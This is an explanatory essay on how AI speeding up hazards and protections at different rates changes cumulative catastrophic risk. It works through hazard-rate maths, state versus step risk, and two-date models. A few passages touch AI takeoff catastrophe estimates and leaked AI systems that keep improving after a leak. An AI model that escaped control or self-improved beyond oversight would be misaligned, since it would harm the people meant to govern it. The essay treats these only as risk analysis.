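# Uneven acceleration across scientific fields and its effect on cumulative catastrophic risk

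## Why the relative speed of different fields matters

Artificial intelligence speeds up some scientific fields far more than others. A proof in mathematics needs thought and computing time, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse. Research produces both dangers, such as new weapons, and protections, such as vaccines, and a danger and its protection may come from different fields. Uniform acceleration means every process affecting risk speeds up by the same factor. Under uneven acceleration the factors differ, so a danger can arrive long before its protection or long after it.

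MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the contrast with a thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They imagine everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this compressed century, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

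If everything ran ten times faster, including human thought, none of this would matter much. Kennedy's 20 minutes would hold as much deliberation as three hours and twenty minutes did in the original, and the same events would happen in the same order over a shorter period. The second version of the experiment speeds up only technology. For people, this would be like living through a century of normal length while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a long waking day. Robert F. Kennedy, the President's brother, who took part in the missile negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement of one crisis, and it applies only to the second version, in which people have less time to decide but don't think any faster.

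Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead, and its committee met on the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the results of the final trials came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the notice rule was part of the reason for the delay. If research moved ten times faster, those 15 days would bring as many discoveries as 150 days did before.

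The real case probably lies between the two versions. AI advisers could help people decide faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse grant. They claim that AI "accelerates and reorders" the arrival of problems, but expressly do not argue that a century of progress in a decade would be worse than the same progress at the usual speed. This leaves open whether faster discovery changes the total chance of catastrophe or only its date.

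Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, considers a related question in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He supposes that every kind of progress jumps ahead by one year. If an outside event such as the Sun burning out ends humanity, the jump does not change the end date. If something humanity invents ends it, the end comes a year sooner. Ord does not try to judge which ending is more likely. He adds that advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others is a different intervention, which could change how long humanity lasts. However, both of his simple cases assume that humanity will certainly end, so only the date can change. Studying the total chance of catastrophe requires a model in which catastrophe may never happen.

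### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two quantitative senses of "risk": the probability of an unwanted event, and that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. The question about acceleration concerns the first sense.

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. For an old boiler that still works, the hazard rate is the chance per year that it now breaks down, which may rise as the boiler ages or fall after a good service.

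Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time. Take a cyclist who faces a hazard rate of 0.5 per year for a first puncture, rides for four years and then gives up cycling. The cumulative risk is 4 × 0.5 = 2. That number is plainly not a probability, since no probability exceeds 1, and turning it into one takes a further step. Cut the four years into many short slices. If δ is the hazard rate and Δt the length of a slice, the chance of getting through one slice unharmed is 1 − δΔt. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms, and as the slices shrink the product approaches e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk and e is about 2.718. So:

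probability that the event ever happens = 1 − e^(−X)

For the cyclist this gives 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%.

Suppose a catastrophe has a constant hazard rate of 1% per year. Over ten years the hazard adds up to 0.1, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because the hazard in later years matters only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. The difference hardly matters at low rates, but at 10% per year the hazard adds up to 1 over ten years, while the probability is 63%.

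If the hazard rate stays at 1% per year forever, its sum over time is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if the rate falls quickly enough for that sum to stay finite. If the rate starts at 1% per year and halves every fifty years, the sum is about 0.72 and the probability that a catastrophe ever occurs is about 51%. The rate's later path can therefore matter more than its level this year. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), one of the formal models of the subject, uses the same distinction to show that acceleration may raise the risk per period in the short run and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs.

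Recent work on AI uses the same conversion over a shorter span. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, starts from a 75% probability of catastrophe during takeoff, the period of very fast AI progress. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. The 75% is an assumption used to calibrate the model, not a result, and it excludes any catastrophe after takeoff.

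### State risk and transition risk

Whether faster progress helps or harms depends a good deal on the type of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Transition risk, which many writers call step risk, comes from developing or introducing a technology, regardless of how long the world then lives with it.

Living in a house with bad wiring is an everyday example of state risk, since a fire could start any night and the total risk grows with each year spent there. Replacing the wiring carries a transition risk, because the electrician may get a shock during the job. That risk doesn't depend on how long the new wiring lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as a planetary example of state risk. If nobody can deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029.

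The same technology can create both a transition risk and a state risk. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Given what physicists knew then, this was a transition risk, because the first test would settle the question permanently. The nuclear arsenals that followed created a state risk, which has accumulated ever since.

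State risk and step risk respond differently to speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), another model of AI takeoff, counts state risk per month spent at a given level of capability and step risk per unit of capability gained. Doubling the speed of progress halves the state risk because AI spends half as many months at each level. It also doubles the step risk per month, but over half as many months, so the total step risk stays the same. That total depends on how far AI advances, "not on how fast". For the same reason, a pause in development in *Agreements Have a Clock* stops the step hazard while the state hazard continues. The baseline there splits the total hazard of 1.39 equally between the two, and either half alone would mean a 50% chance of catastrophe.

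A commenter in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised two extreme cases that test whether a person thinks of risk mainly as state risk or transition risk. In the first, growth halts for a thousand years. If all risk were state risk, danger would accumulate throughout, but the commenter expected it to fall almost to nothing because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. In the second, growth runs to its end in an instant. State risk would have no time to accumulate, but the commenter expected so many inventions at once to be very dangerous. Both reactions treat most of the risk as transition risk. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who appears to have originated the distinction, leans the same way about AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he judges the state risks of waiting for advanced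 AI to be low relative to the step, or transition, risk of AI itself.

Speed leaves transition risk unchanged only if each step is equally dangerous at any pace. Hurrying can make a step more dangerous, just as an electrician in a hurry makes more mistakes. And if precautions take a fixed number of years to work out, fewer will be ready when a technology arrives sooner. The risk then depends on how fast the technology develops relative to the precautions.

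### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it. As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and he attributes this to luck. His hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, in the sense that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely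 likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. He leaves open whether this is true. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, have since used the urn model to quantify the risk.

In the plain urn metaphor, drawing faster only brings the black ball out sooner, since the balls and their order stay the same. Bostrom points out that the metaphor needs changing before anyone can use it to discuss the order of inventions, because the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and tying some together with string so that pulling out one drags others along.

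In his account, a black ball can also stop being black, because vulnerabilities open and close. The discovery of the easy bomb opens a vulnerability, which closes when a later technology makes it affordable to stop such explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such technology is possible and the knowledge is never lost, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Much of the danger therefore depends on how long the vulnerability stays open, which the plain urn does not represent.

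### Where the question comes from

Concern about the order in which technologies arrive predates the urn metaphor. Bostrom discussed it in section 9.4 of *Existential Risks*, a 2002 article in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, where he coined "differential technological development" for the policy of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. His leading example was molecular nanotechnology. He thought a destructive self-replicating robot would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so he expected a "period of vulnerability". He wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack. He was also wary of biology, noting that a mousepox virus that Australian researchers had made by accident killed half of the vaccinated mice.

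In the same section, Bostrom argues for getting superintelligence early because it would make progress in nanotechnology much steeper and so shorten the vulnerable period. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that this is "not obvious at all", because superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. The disagreement is about relative speed, since a general speed-up shortens the vulnerable period only if defence speeds up enough.

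Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* also discusses the order in which technologies should be developed, under the heading "Preferred order of arrival". "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (*Global Policy*, 2019) adds that order matters even if every possible technology will eventually be developed. It argues that protections should come before the threats they address or, failing that, as soon afterward as possible, so that other countermeasures "(or luck)" can keep the world safe in the meantime.

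### Four processes with different speeds

Four processes affect the length of that gap: the discovery of hazards, the discovery of protections, deployment, and collective decision-making. AI may speed up each by a different factor.

Scientists can discover hazards quickly even without AI. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile from a careers charity, notes that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before Hiroshima. A tenfold speed-up would shorten that to about fourteen months. However, Bostrom allows that a new destructive technique may require specialist skill and equipment for several years, limiting who can use it and leaving some time for a response.

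Protections include vaccines, sensors, software repairs and methods for controlling AI systems. It is not always clear whether a technology counts as one. Nielsen recalls that many analysts of the American "Star Wars" programme, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles, thought it would make a first strike more tempting.

Deployment is everything between a working invention and its use by the people it should protect, including manufacture, installation and training. A vaccine that exists only in a laboratory protects nobody. In 2002, Bostrom already called for defences to be "deployed", which requires much more than inventing them.

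Collective decisions are the laws, approvals, treaties and choices in a crisis that people have to make together. Some are part of deployment, such as approving a vaccine. Others don't depend on any protective invention. Nobody has found a reliable defence against nuclear attack, yet only nine states had nuclear weapons seventy-three years after Hiroshima, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation.

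## Cumulative risk when everything speeds up equally

Suppose AI speeds up discovery, protection, deployment and collective decisions by the same factor. Dangerous periods then begin sooner but also end sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, for state risk, a uniform acceleration either lowers the chance that catastrophe ever happens or leaves it unchanged.

The model represents the state of the world by a single number, the technology level A, which rises without limit. Each level has its own hazard rate, δ(A), which is always above zero. A world at a given level may have both engineered pathogens and the vaccines and quarantines that contain them, and δ(A) is the danger that remains despite those defenses.

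### From years to technology levels

In a hypothetical example, technology passes through three stages. The second is the most dangerous, and the danger is negligible after the third.

| Stage | Hazard rate per year | Years at normal speed | Risk added | Years at double speed | Risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.025 |
| Second | 0.4% | 50 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.10 |
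| Third | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 150 | 0.30 | 75 | 0.15 |

The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−0.30), or 74%, at normal speed and e^(−0.15), or 86%, at double speed. Each stage is as dangerous per year as before, but the world spends half as many years in it.

Real technology advances smoothly, so the stages have to shrink to thin slices. Let dA/dt be the speed of progress, in levels per year. Crossing a slice of width dA takes dA divided by that speed, just as a car takes half an hour to cover 30 miles at 60 miles an hour. Multiplying the time in each slice by the hazard rate there, and adding up the slices, gives cumulative risk X in two equivalent forms:

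X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × 1/(dA/dt) dA

The first integral runs over all future time, and the second runs over all technology levels from today's upwards. A change of variables converts the first into the second. This step requires technology to pass through every level exactly once, which rules out a collapse that returns technology to an earlier level.

In the second form, speed appears only in the denominator, so if progress is k times faster at every level, X becomes X/k. A temporary acceleration shrinks only the part of the sum for the levels it covers.

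Acceleration raises cumulative risk in the short term, so people living through it could easily think it a mistake. By year 50, the fast world in the table has spent 25 years in the most dangerous stage and has a 12% chance of having suffered a catastrophe, compared with 5% in the slow world. The cumulative risks are equal in year 75, when the fast world is safe but the slow one still has half of its risk ahead. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down even where concern for the long term is not.

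### When catastrophe is certain anyway

All of this assumes that X is finite. If the hazard rate falls too slowly, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Skipping ten years removes only a finite amount from X, and dividing X by ten still leaves it infinite, so neither lowers the risk.

The one exception is a permanent acceleration that keeps growing, which can make an infinite sum finite. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the acceleration. If A grows as 1 + t, the sum is still infinite, but if it grows as (1 + t)², the sum is 1 and humanity has a 37% chance of surviving forever.

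Even when catastrophe is certain, speeding up can bring it sooner. A world that stays at a hazard rate of 0.01% a year can expect to last 10,000 years, whereas one that moves quickly to a permanent 1% can expect to last only 100. Ord's essay for Forethought describes a similar case, in which an invention ends humanity soon after its discovery.

State risk keeps accumulating even if progress stops altogether. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is about 1 in 22,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to face the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century again, and if this cycle repeated enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

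The derivation doesn't settle which of the two cases describes the real world. Many writers believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if humanity survives long enough. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that they mostly assert this without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that technology may have raised the hazard rate so far, in which case accelerating it based on this result alone would mean relying on "blind hope" that the trend reverses. They also offer an economic reason why it might reverse, since richer societies buy more safety.

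### A leap of ten years

To quantify the effect, they simulate a world that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year. In year 75, which represents the present, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year, an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The rate rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls. In the simulation, the chance of surviving from the present onwards is about 65%.

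Now let this world jump overnight to where it would have been ten years later. The hazard rate immediately rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%, because it grows with technology during this period. But the world never lives through the ten years it skipped, and their hazard would have added up to

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011

Lowering the cumulative risk by 0.011 multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, which raises it from 65% to about 65.7%.

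That is a small gain for a ten-year leap, and the 65% is not a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner took some of the values from macroeconomics and chose others to make the curve easy to read. The proportional gain, however, depends only on the hazard in the skipped years. If that hazard were ten times higher, the leap would multiply the chance of survival by about 1.12, whatever the initial chance. A ten-year standstill at today's hazard of 0.1% a year would add 0.01 to the cumulative risk and lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 points.

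The leap has to last. If technology jumped ahead for one year and then returned to its old path, the world would still face the hazard of every later year. It would only have replaced one year's hazard with that of a more technologically advanced year, which is higher while hazard is rising with technology.

### Risk from each new technology

Suppose transition risk comes from twenty experiments, each with a 1% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving them all is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, whether they take twenty years or two. The economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of growth works this way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the December 2025 version of their paper that an acceleration which only brings such experiments forward "leaves cumulative risk unchanged" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, a business commentary). Stopping for good would lower cumulative risk because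 the remaining experiments would never happen.

The same experiments may be more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another. A health service that could contain either of two laboratory accidents might fail if both happened in the same week. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The time spent at each level is inversely proportional to speed, so going k times faster multiplies cumulative transition risk by k^(ζ−1). Acceleration therefore raises this risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1. They leave the value of ζ open.

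### When only the date changes

The same formula covers state risk, for which ζ is zero. Starting from a 65% chance of survival, doubling the speed of progress has these effects:

| What happens to the yearly hazard at each level | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (pure state risk) | Halves | 81% |
| Rises by 41% (ζ = 0.5) | Falls by 29% | 74% |
| Doubles (fixed risk per technology) | Unchanged | 65% |
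| Rises 2.8 times (ζ = 1.5) | Rises by 41% | 54% |
| Quadruples (ζ = 2) | Doubles | 42% |

As long as humanity has some chance of surviving, acceleration shifts the timing of risk without changing the total only if transition risk is fixed and all fields speed up equally. Otherwise, speed changes the total risk, and whether it rises or falls depends on how strongly the yearly hazard responds to speed.

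Some dangers that look like state risks may belong in the middle row. Nuclear arsenals are the standard example of a state risk, but much of their danger comes from crises. If progress, diplomacy and quarrels between states all ran ten times faster, crises might also come ten times as often. A decade would then contain a century's worth of crises, and the total risk would be unchanged. Faster progress reduces total state risk only if the triggers of catastrophe speed up less than technology does, or not at all, as with asteroid impacts.

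### The safest speed

The future probably holds both state risks and transition risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a single spike of transition risk, and notes that delaying it gives existing state risks more time to accumulate.

Suppose, for illustration, that at today's speed state risk contributes 0.4 to the cumulative total and transition risk contributes 0.1, with ζ = 2. Going k times faster changes the total to 0.4/k + 0.1k. At today's speed the total is 0.5, which gives a 61% chance of survival. Doubling the speed gives the lowest possible total, 0.4, and a 67% chance. At ten times today's speed the total is 1.04 and the chance drops to 35%. So a moderate acceleration can be safer and a large one much more dangerous, even when everything speeds up equally.

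The December 2025 version of the paper is mainly about this safest speed. In its abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that the growth rate with the lowest risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". This rate can't be zero while any state risk exists, because a standstill would let that risk accumulate forever. But if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, the safest speed is finite, and a world already moving faster than that would lower its risk by slowing down. 2PM's conclusion that risk "is not eliminated by waiting" but "outrun" therefore goes too far.

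*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same accounting to AI takeoff, using the 75% probability of catastrophe and the equal split between state and step risk described earlier. Doubling the speed at every level would then lower the probability to about 65%, and no speed could bring it below the 50% that comes from step risk alone.

Gan also studies slower development in the special case where safety research achieves nothing. A limit on the computing power for capability research stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A twelve-month pause at the very start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. Waiting with a fairly harmless early model adds only 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, and the developer later passes through the most dangerous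 levels faster, which removes 0.20. If the pause starts after about month 13, the waiting adds more hazard than the faster passage removes. The benefit also assumes that step risk is no worse at high speed. Gan acknowledges that if it is worse, the faster development after the pause could make the pause harmful.

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list what someone would have to believe to apply their result to AI:

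- AI will speed up technological development across the board.
- The hazard rate depends mainly on the state of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of development.
- Policymakers will strike the best available balance between consumption and safety.

Someone who accepts all three beliefs should prefer faster AI development, even if reducing cumulative risk is their only goal. The third belief is doubtful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from the best available. The second belief is easier to accept if the third is true, because good policy can offset some of the extra danger of going faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call their treatment of transition risk "in no sense a thorough study".

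The first belief matters most when AI helps some fields more than others. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* observes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent technology by a single level, A, and study only how fast it grows. Their model therefore cannot show dangerous technologies advancing ahead of protective ones. The slides state that the result has no bearing on whether to slow particular sectors of AI development. In the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the result covers only "a perfectly balanced acceleration" of everything that affects the hazard rate. They also construct a case in which safety measures follow a fixed schedule and faster technology makes catastrophe certain.

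## Cumulative risk when hazards and protections speed up unequally

The case in which faster technology makes catastrophe certain needs only two quantities. One is the technology level A, and in this example more technology always means more danger. The other is x, which falls as safety policies and tools improve. The hazard rate is A times x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology speed up but keep x on its own clock, falling as (1 + t)^(−2) at every time t, whatever technology does. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2), and for any k below 1 the cumulative risk is

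X = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k)

At k = 0.5 this comes to 2, so humanity has a 14% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. At k = 1.5 the hazard rate falls only as 1/√(1 + t), so the sum grows without limit and that chance is zero.

The acceleration in this example is so large that after 9 units of time, the faster world has the technology that the slower world would reach after 999. But the speed alone isn't fatal. If x had sped up in the same way, it would have fallen as (1 + t)^(−6), the cumulative risk would have been about 0.29, and the chance of survival would have been 75%.

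Modest speed-ups follow the same pattern. Starting from k = 0.5, doubling the speed of one or both quantities has these effects:

| What moves twice as fast | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 14% |
| Technology and safety measures | 1 | 37% |
| Technology only | 2.57 | 8% |
| Safety measures only | 0.81 | 44% |

All of this assumes that x does not depend on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study the opposite extreme, in which a planner continually chooses the best balance between safety and consumption as technology advances. With the values in their simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate while society sacrifices nothing for safety. Once society begins making sacrifices, the same doubling lowers the hazard rate by about 13%, because richer people give up more consumption to be safe.

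A participant in the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman's objection that no such planner exists. He argues that even the largest countries bear only a small part of the harm they risk causing, and that they may spend on dangerous technology for fear of falling behind a rival, no matter how rich they are. In his view, a world that chose its risks collectively would have no nuclear arsenals. If Shulman is right, growing wealth won't reliably reduce x, and researchers have to study the speed of safety measures separately from the speed of technology.

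### A model with two dates

A simpler model, with invented numbers, gives a definite answer to the question of how fast a protection has to be. Without AI, a hazard would arrive in year 20 and a working, deployed protection against it in year 30. The hazard rate is 1% a year between those dates and zero otherwise.

Call the two dates H and P. AI speeds up the arrival of the hazard by a factor a and the arrival of the protection by a factor b. Then:

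unprotected period = P/b − H/a

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−0.01 × unprotected period)

If the first line gives a negative number, the protection arrives first and the unprotected period is zero.

| Speed-up of hazard | Speed-up of protection | Hazard arrives | Protection arrives | Unprotected period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years | 9.5% |
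| 10 times | 10 times | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year | 1.0% |
| 10 times | 4 times | Year 2 | Year 7.5 | 5.5 years | 5.4% |
| 10 times | 2 times | Year 2 | Year 15 | 13 years | 12.2% |
| 10 times | None | Year 2 | Year 30 | 28 years | 24.4% |

In the third row, the hazard speeds up two and a half times as much as the protection, and the risk still falls by almost half. The break-even speed-up is the value of b at which the unprotected period is exactly as long as it would have been without AI. Setting P/b − H/a equal to P − H and solving for b gives

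break-even speed-up = P/(P − H + H/a)

For a hazard that comes ten times sooner, the break-even speed-up is 30/(10 + 2) = 2.5. As a grows, H/a approaches zero and the break-even speed-up approaches 30/10 = 3. Speeding up the protection threefold would therefore keep the risk from rising even if the hazard arrived immediately.

The protection can speed up by a smaller factor than the hazard because it starts with a longer wait. A tenfold speed-up brings the hazard forward by 18 years, from year 20 to year 2. To keep the gap between them at 10 years, the protection must also arrive 18 years sooner, in year 12 instead of year 30, which takes a speed-up of only 2.5 times. However much the hazard speeds up, it can't come forward by more than its original 20 years.

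*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likens faster technology to a slowing of everything that doesn't speed up with it. In the two-date model, speeding up the hazard 10 times and the protection 2.5 times is the same as slowing the protection to a quarter of its speed and then speeding up both 10 times. Slowing the protection moves it from year 30 to year 120 and lengthens the unprotected period from 10 years to 100. Speeding up both shortens that period back to 10 years. Uneven acceleration therefore combines a harmful change with a helpful one, and the two cancel at the break-even speed-up.

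The speed-up a protection needs to break even, meaning that acceleration has made things no worse, is sensitive to the original dates. If the protection would have come in year 21, one year after the hazard, it needs a speed-up of 7 against a tenfold faster hazard, and up to 21 against an even faster one. If it would have come in year 60, a speed-up of 1.43 is enough against the tenfold faster hazard. Breaking even in the second case is still not safe, since 40 unprotected years carry a 33% risk with or without AI.

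For a hazard that already exists, H is zero and the break-even speed-up is 1, so any acceleration of the protection lowers the risk. In the same online discussion, Philip Trammell guessed that most of the hazard at present comes from things like existing nuclear stockpiles and climate instability, and only a minor part from ongoing research. But he also pointed out that most of the risk Toby Ord estimates for this century comes from developments Ord expects later in the century.

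### Does the hazard prompt the protection?

The published model most similar to the two-date model is in Clancy (2023), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, a report on whether faster science is desirable if it also enables people to engineer deadly viruses. In his main model, ordinary science determines when the "time of perils" begins, but only something outside ordinary science, such as transformative AI, can end it. Faster science therefore starts the dangerous period sooner without ending it any sooner. In the two-date model, moving the hazard one year earlier without moving the protection gives 11 unprotected years and a risk of 10.4%.

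Clancy then asks whether better science could offset the extra year by making every dangerous year a little safer. He finds that it could if a programme that advances science by a year also cut the annual risk of extinction by about 2%. He estimates that a typical year of science lowers ordinary mortality risks by about 0.26%. The required cut would be larger if the dangerous period were shorter, because the extra year would add proportionally more to it. With the invented dates above, which give a period of ten years, the annual risk would have to fall by 9%.

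He also considers a more hopeful possibility, in which ordinary science both starts and ends the time of perils. If both dates advance "at roughly similar rates", the dangerous period gets shorter. This holds when the waits until both dates shrink by the same factor, because making both dates earlier by the same number of years would leave the period the same length.

Clancy is hopeful because research responds to danger. The US National Institutes of Health spend roughly in proportion to the deaths each disease causes, although no official policy requires it. The budget of their infectious disease institute rose sharply in the 1980s in response to AIDS and again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of new academic papers were about Covid.

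The result changes if work on the protection starts only when the hazard arrives. Suppose that without AI the hazard still arrives in year 20 and the protection, which takes ten years to develop, in year 30. If AI makes work on the protection b times faster, the world is unprotected for 10/b years, however much the hazard speeds up. With the hazard ten times faster and the protection twice as fast, the unprotected period is 5 years and the risk is 4.9%, compared with 13 years and 12.2% in the earlier version of the model. Without AI, both versions have the same 10-year unprotected period, so the same speed-ups lower the risk in this version and raise it in the earlier one.

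Most protections probably need both kinds of work. A vaccine against a new virus draws on decades of general vaccine science, which can fall behind a faster hazard, and on specific work that can't start until somebody has the virus. Clancy's figures also measure effort rather than protection, which can take years to follow. Effective combination treatment for HIV came about fifteen years after doctors first described AIDS. A society also has to survive a first disaster to respond to it, though Clancy notes that forecasters consider a survivable engineered pandemic much more likely than one that causes extinction.

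### The effect of a fixed deployment time

So far, a single speed-up factor has applied to the whole period between today and a working protection. This example splits those 30 years into 18 of research and 12 of deployment. The hazard again comes ten times sooner, in year 2.

| Speed-up of research | Speed-up of deployment | Protection arrives | Unprotected period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
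| 10 times | None | Year 13.8 | 11.8 years | 11.1% |
| 100 times | None | Year 12.2 | 10.2 years | 9.7% |
| 10 times | 1.5 times | Year 9.8 | 7.8 years | 7.5% |
| 10 times | 10 times | Year 3 | 1 year | 1.0% |

In the first row, protective research is as fast as the hazard, but the risk is still higher than the 9.5% of a world without AI. Faster research can't fix this, because even if the research took no time, the 12 years of deployment would leave the world unprotected from year 2 to year 12, exactly as long as without AI.

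Once research is fast, speeding up deployment helps more than speeding up research further. Increasing the research speedup from 10 times to 100 times saves 1.6 years, while making deployment 50% faster saves 4 years. With research 10 times faster, deployment needs to be only about 18% faster for the protection as a whole to break even.

Research itself can have slow stages. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* relays Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) is easier to divide among many workers than work on a safe version. If so, adding AI researchers would speed up the dangerous work more. Some lessons also come only with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns how dangerous a technology is partly by using more of it and partly by waiting. If five of the 18 research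 years were spent waiting, making the rest of the research ten times faster would leave the world unprotected for 16.3 years, with a 15% risk.

But hazards can have slow stages too. Suppose the hazard's 20 years consist of 8 years of research and 12 years of building factories, and only the research gets ten times faster. The hazard then arrives in year 12.8 and the protection in year 13.8, leaving one year unprotected. A protection's fixed deployment time is harmful when the hazard has no similar delay. A weapon that needs industrial plants has such a delay, whereas malicious software that anyone can copy has almost none.

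### A hazard rate that changes

The model has also assumed that every unprotected year is equally dangerous, but crises between states, or other triggers of catastrophe, may speed up too. If they come ten times as often, the hazard rate is 10% a year. If the hazard also arrives ten times faster and the protection only twice as fast, the risk is 73%. The protection's break-even speed-up rises from 2.5 to 10, because more frequent triggers cancel the helpful part of the acceleration.

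The rate may also rise from year to year as more people gain access to a dangerous technology. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A dangerous AI capability would first appear in models from the developers with the largest computing budgets, then become accessible to more and more others.

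This can be represented by a hazard rate that starts at zero when the hazard arrives and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year. Over an unprotected period of U years, the cumulative hazard is 0.001 × U², which for ten years equals the 0.1 of the original model. The total now also depends on a third speed, that at which access spreads, and AI may increase that as well.

| Speed-ups | Constant hazard rate | Rate rises with access | Rate rises, access spreads 10 times faster |
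|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 10 times, protection 10 times | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Hazard 10 times, protection 2 times | 12.2% | 15.5% | 82% |

The 82% is an exaggeration, because the hazard rate reaches 26% a year by the end of the 13 years, and a real hazard rate would level off once everyone who wanted access had it. The direction of the effect is still to be expected. With faster spread, the protection needs a speed-up of 5.8 rather than 2.5 to break even.

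When the rate rises like this, the last unprotected years add the most risk. Shortening the period from 13 years to 12 removes 25 times as much cumulative risk as the first year adds. Pilz and colleagues accordingly stress the time between a leading developer's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Leading developers' stronger models could help build defences in that time, although Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour the attacker.

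*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that AI progress could leave society less time to adapt and make the spread of capabilities more dangerous, partly because leaked AI systems might keep improving after the leak. But it also says that wider access can strengthen defences against misuse, which would lower the hazard rate. The table does not include that effect.

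### Partial protection

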